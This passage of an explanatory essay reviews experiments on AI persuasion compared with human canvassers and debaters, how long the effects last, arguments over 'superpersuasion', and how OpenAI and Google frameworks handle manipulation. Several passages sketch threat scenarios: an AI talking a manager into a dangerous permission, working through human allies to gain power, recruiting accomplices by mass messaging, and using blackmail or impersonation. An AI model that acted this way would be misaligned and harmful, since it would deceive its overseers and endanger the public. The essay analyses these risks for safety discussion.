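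It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to the listener. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

### Getting people to pay

The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation, each listener could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

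The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7. (Clark, in *Import AI 462*, gives 10.8 from an earlier version of the paper.) The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, though most of their experience was presumably in speaking to people.

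The result matters because people can change their answer on a scale without changing what they do. But the sum was very small, the listener had only just received it, and few people object to the charity. Persuading someone to give 21 pence more to children in need is weak evidence of being able to persuade them to hand over a password.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to return. Of those from the first three experiments, 2,782 rated the same positions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants were given a new chance to donate, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable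 effect.

A single conversation with a machine still had some effect after ten months. People who had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would probably not have kept it up for that long. But most of the effect was gone by then, and the researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance.

How much this fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. The programmer needs the manager to agree only long enough to sign. A system trying to get a country to elect a friendly government, or its own developers to trust it for years, would have to keep persuading people.

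Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Suppose that each conversation moves a listener by 13 points and that 40 per cent of any shift remains a month later, which is close to what the earlier study of 19 models found. If the effects simply added up, one conversation a month would eventually produce a shift of about 22 points (13 ÷ 0.6), measured just after the latest conversation. Many people already talk to a chatbot every week, and at that frequency the shift would be nearly 70 points. Most people don't have that much room left to move on the scale, so simple addition must fail at some point, but the difference shows why frequency could matter more than the strength of any one conversation.

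### What paid volunteers cannot show

The listeners had signed up for paid studies and agreed to talk. In ordinary life, people can ignore a message, and most do not spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

In the experiments, the AI competed only with strangers, not with friends, doctors or anyone else the listener already knew. The manager might trust a colleague of twenty years over an AI with better arguments. The experiments also did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. Face to face, a human might gain from rapport and standing, although the paper cites research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. The software also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply.

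Finally, each listener heard only one side, from one persuader, on a subject where he lost nothing by changing his mind. A manager deciding whether to grant a dangerous permission can ask a colleague, or another AI, what is wrong with the letter.

Most of these limits suggest that the AI would be less persuasive outside the experiments, but some suggest it could be more persuasive. The researchers told the models to inform people, and an ethics committee approved the work. The models could not threaten anyone, pose as a relative or spend months becoming someone's only friend. A system that used such tactics might be much more persuasive, but no responsible researcher will run an experiment to measure the difference.

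### Why the lead doesn't reveal the ceiling

Beating the experts shows that they had not reached the limit of what is possible in this kind of conversation, but it doesn't show how far above them the limit is. Chess programs improved a great deal after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and today's programs would easily beat that computer. Noughts and crosses allows no such improvement, because any careful adult can force a draw against a perfect player.

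Some signs suggest that persuasion by text leaves less room for skill to make a difference than chess does. World-class debaters, even with research and practice, were only 3.6 points more persuasive than randomly chosen people, and the researchers could detect hardly any difference among the debaters. If skill made a large difference, the champions should have stood out more. However, all the humans typed slowly, which may have held back the best of them more than the rest.

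The AI's own advantage is also limited by how much people can read. The AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which take seven or eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 points. If a similar gain required another threefold increase, the AI would have to make about 110 claims, which would take some 5,700 words at its present rate. Reading them would take 23 minutes, longer than the typical conversation of 14 minutes.

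A better persuader could instead persuade more with the same number of words. In the experiments, the AI only matched the coached debaters when held to human speed and length, so there is no evidence yet that it chooses its words better than they do. But the experiments covered only models available by May 2026, which nobody had trained specifically for these conversations. To look for a ceiling, researchers could test each new generation of models at the same length and speed. If the scores stopped rising while the models kept improving at everything else, that would be decent evidence of a limit.

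### The dispute over extreme persuasion

Much of the old argument's force comes from imagining an advantage in persuasion far larger than a few points. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the first version of OpenAI's safety framework set its highest threshold for persuasion at content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. No published experiment has shown persuasion close to that strong.

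Sceptics doubt that anyone could persuade people at will. Famous politicians usually rose to power once, in one country, at a moment that suited them, so luck and timing may explain as much as talent. Good salespeople succeed partly by finding customers who already want to buy. People also adapt to manipulation, whereas a software security hole stays open until somebody patches it. People who have fallen for a trick warn each other, and rivals who stand to lose power push back. People may also have evolved defences against manipulation, since they have had to deal with liars for as long as they have had language.

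The main reply is that an AI wouldn't need to be able to persuade almost anyone of anything. With only human abilities, Lenin, Napoleon and Hitler each gained enough power to command armies and industries. An AI that matched them could work through a human ally who appeared in public on its behalf. It could also wait for an opportunity, as Lenin did through years of failure before a war gave him one. Meanwhile, it could support many allies at once and drop those who got nowhere.

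This reply lowers the bar a good deal, but historical leaders are a biased sample. For each one, many people with similar ambitions and perhaps similar gifts failed. If luck made the difference, matching a dictator's skill would give an AI only a small chance of matching his success. The AI could improve its odds by supporting many allies, but each one might expose the plan. These leaders also relied on force and organisation as well as words, so their careers are better evidence that a person can seize power than that people can be talked into surrendering it. An AI's opponents would probably also have AI advisers, which these leaders' opponents lacked.

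Another argument for extreme persuasion is that different people fall for different styles, and an AI could master them all. Someone who is immune to preachers may still fall for a flatterer. Suppose there are ten styles of persuasion, each of which works on 10 per cent of people. If susceptibility to each style is independent of susceptibility to the others, an AI that mastered all ten could persuade about 65 per cent of people (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If the same tenth of the population falls for every style, it could still persuade only 10 per cent. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between. The AI would also have to find the right style before the listener lost patience, and the model in Moore and colleagues' game was bad at finding out what its listener wanted.

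The dispute is partly about what "superpersuasion" means. Some people use the word for conversation that listeners can't resist. Others also include bribery, blackmail and impersonation, because these change what people do through communication. Those methods already work on some people and require no new discovery about the mind, so the case for worrying about an AI with money, stolen secrets and a convincing fake voice is much stronger than the case for worrying about its eloquence.

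### Quantity instead of quality

A system could also gain influence by talking to more people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. In their experiments, the AI was just under three times as persuasive as a randomly chosen person. But a system that can hold 10,000 conversations at once would finish them in about a quarter of an hour, while a canvasser would take a career.

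Contacting many people can help an AI recruit a few accomplices as well as sway mass opinion. Bostrom thinks an AI might need only one compliant accomplice. If one stranger in a thousand would agree to receive and mix some unexplained vials, a system that wrote to 5,000 people could expect about five to accept. Doubling its persuasiveness would help no more than doubling the number of people it wrote to, which is usually easier. However, any of the other 4,995 people might call the police.

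Even an AI can have difficulty reaching people, because platforms check accounts and people have limited attention. People might also learn to dismiss anything an AI wrote, though so far labelling messages as AI-generated has not made the messages less persuasive. Reaching more people also doesn't help when a particular person has to agree, such as when a programmer needs permission that only one manager in the company can grant.

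If reach matters most, it also matters who controls the systems that have it. Clark worries about leaving persuasive AI to the market, where it would make advertising more effective, or to governments, which could use it to stay in power. The company that runs a widely used model could tilt public debates by deciding which positions the model will argue for, without making it any more persuasive. Small charities and campaigners might also gain if everyone could afford persuasion of this quality.

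### How OpenAI and Google treat persuasion

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI and Google have moved in opposite directions on persuasion.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first version tracked persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025 because it did not fit the new criteria, which require, among other things, that a risk be severe, measurable, and either immediate or irreversible. When it announced the update, OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

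Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal at the time. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasoning entirely unpersuasive. He also reported that OpenAI's own model o3, in evaluating that reasoning, recommended restoring persuasion at least to the list of abilities the company studies without formally tracking them. OpenAI had a point about measurement, because a drift in public opinion is harder to measure than a working cyberattack. Experiments since then have weakened that argument, at least for single conversations.

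OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Its latest revision is built on five values, including honesty and helping people to exercise their own agency, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that followed these values would not manipulate anyone. But unlike a capability threshold, they don't trigger extra safeguards when a model becomes *able* to manipulate people. OpenAI's approach may still change, because in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

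Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. According to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still includes the level. It also introduced lower levels meant to catch significant risks earlier, but not for manipulation.

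Google DeepMind (2026) calls the manipulation level exploratory. Its researchers measure both how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries to. They randomly assign volunteers to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, a model without that steering, or no AI at all. This separates ability from inclination more clearly than most of the studies described so far. What happens after a bad result is less certain, because the framework relies on Google's own judgement with little outside accountability. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this.

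Google's manipulation level also differs from the old argument in the danger it addresses, which is people misusing a model. The safeguards it requires on how a model is used apply when Google releases the model to outsiders, not when staff use it internally. The programmer and its manager work for the same company, so those safeguards would not cover a letter from one to the other. A separate section of the framework covers models that might evade their developers' control, and it has its own level for stealth and situational awareness.

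OpenAI has tightened its internal controls since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal use that involves tools. Cutting a model off from the internet also keeps it from practising persuasion on the public. But OpenAI's own employees later use the model, including some who help decide what it will be allowed to do next.
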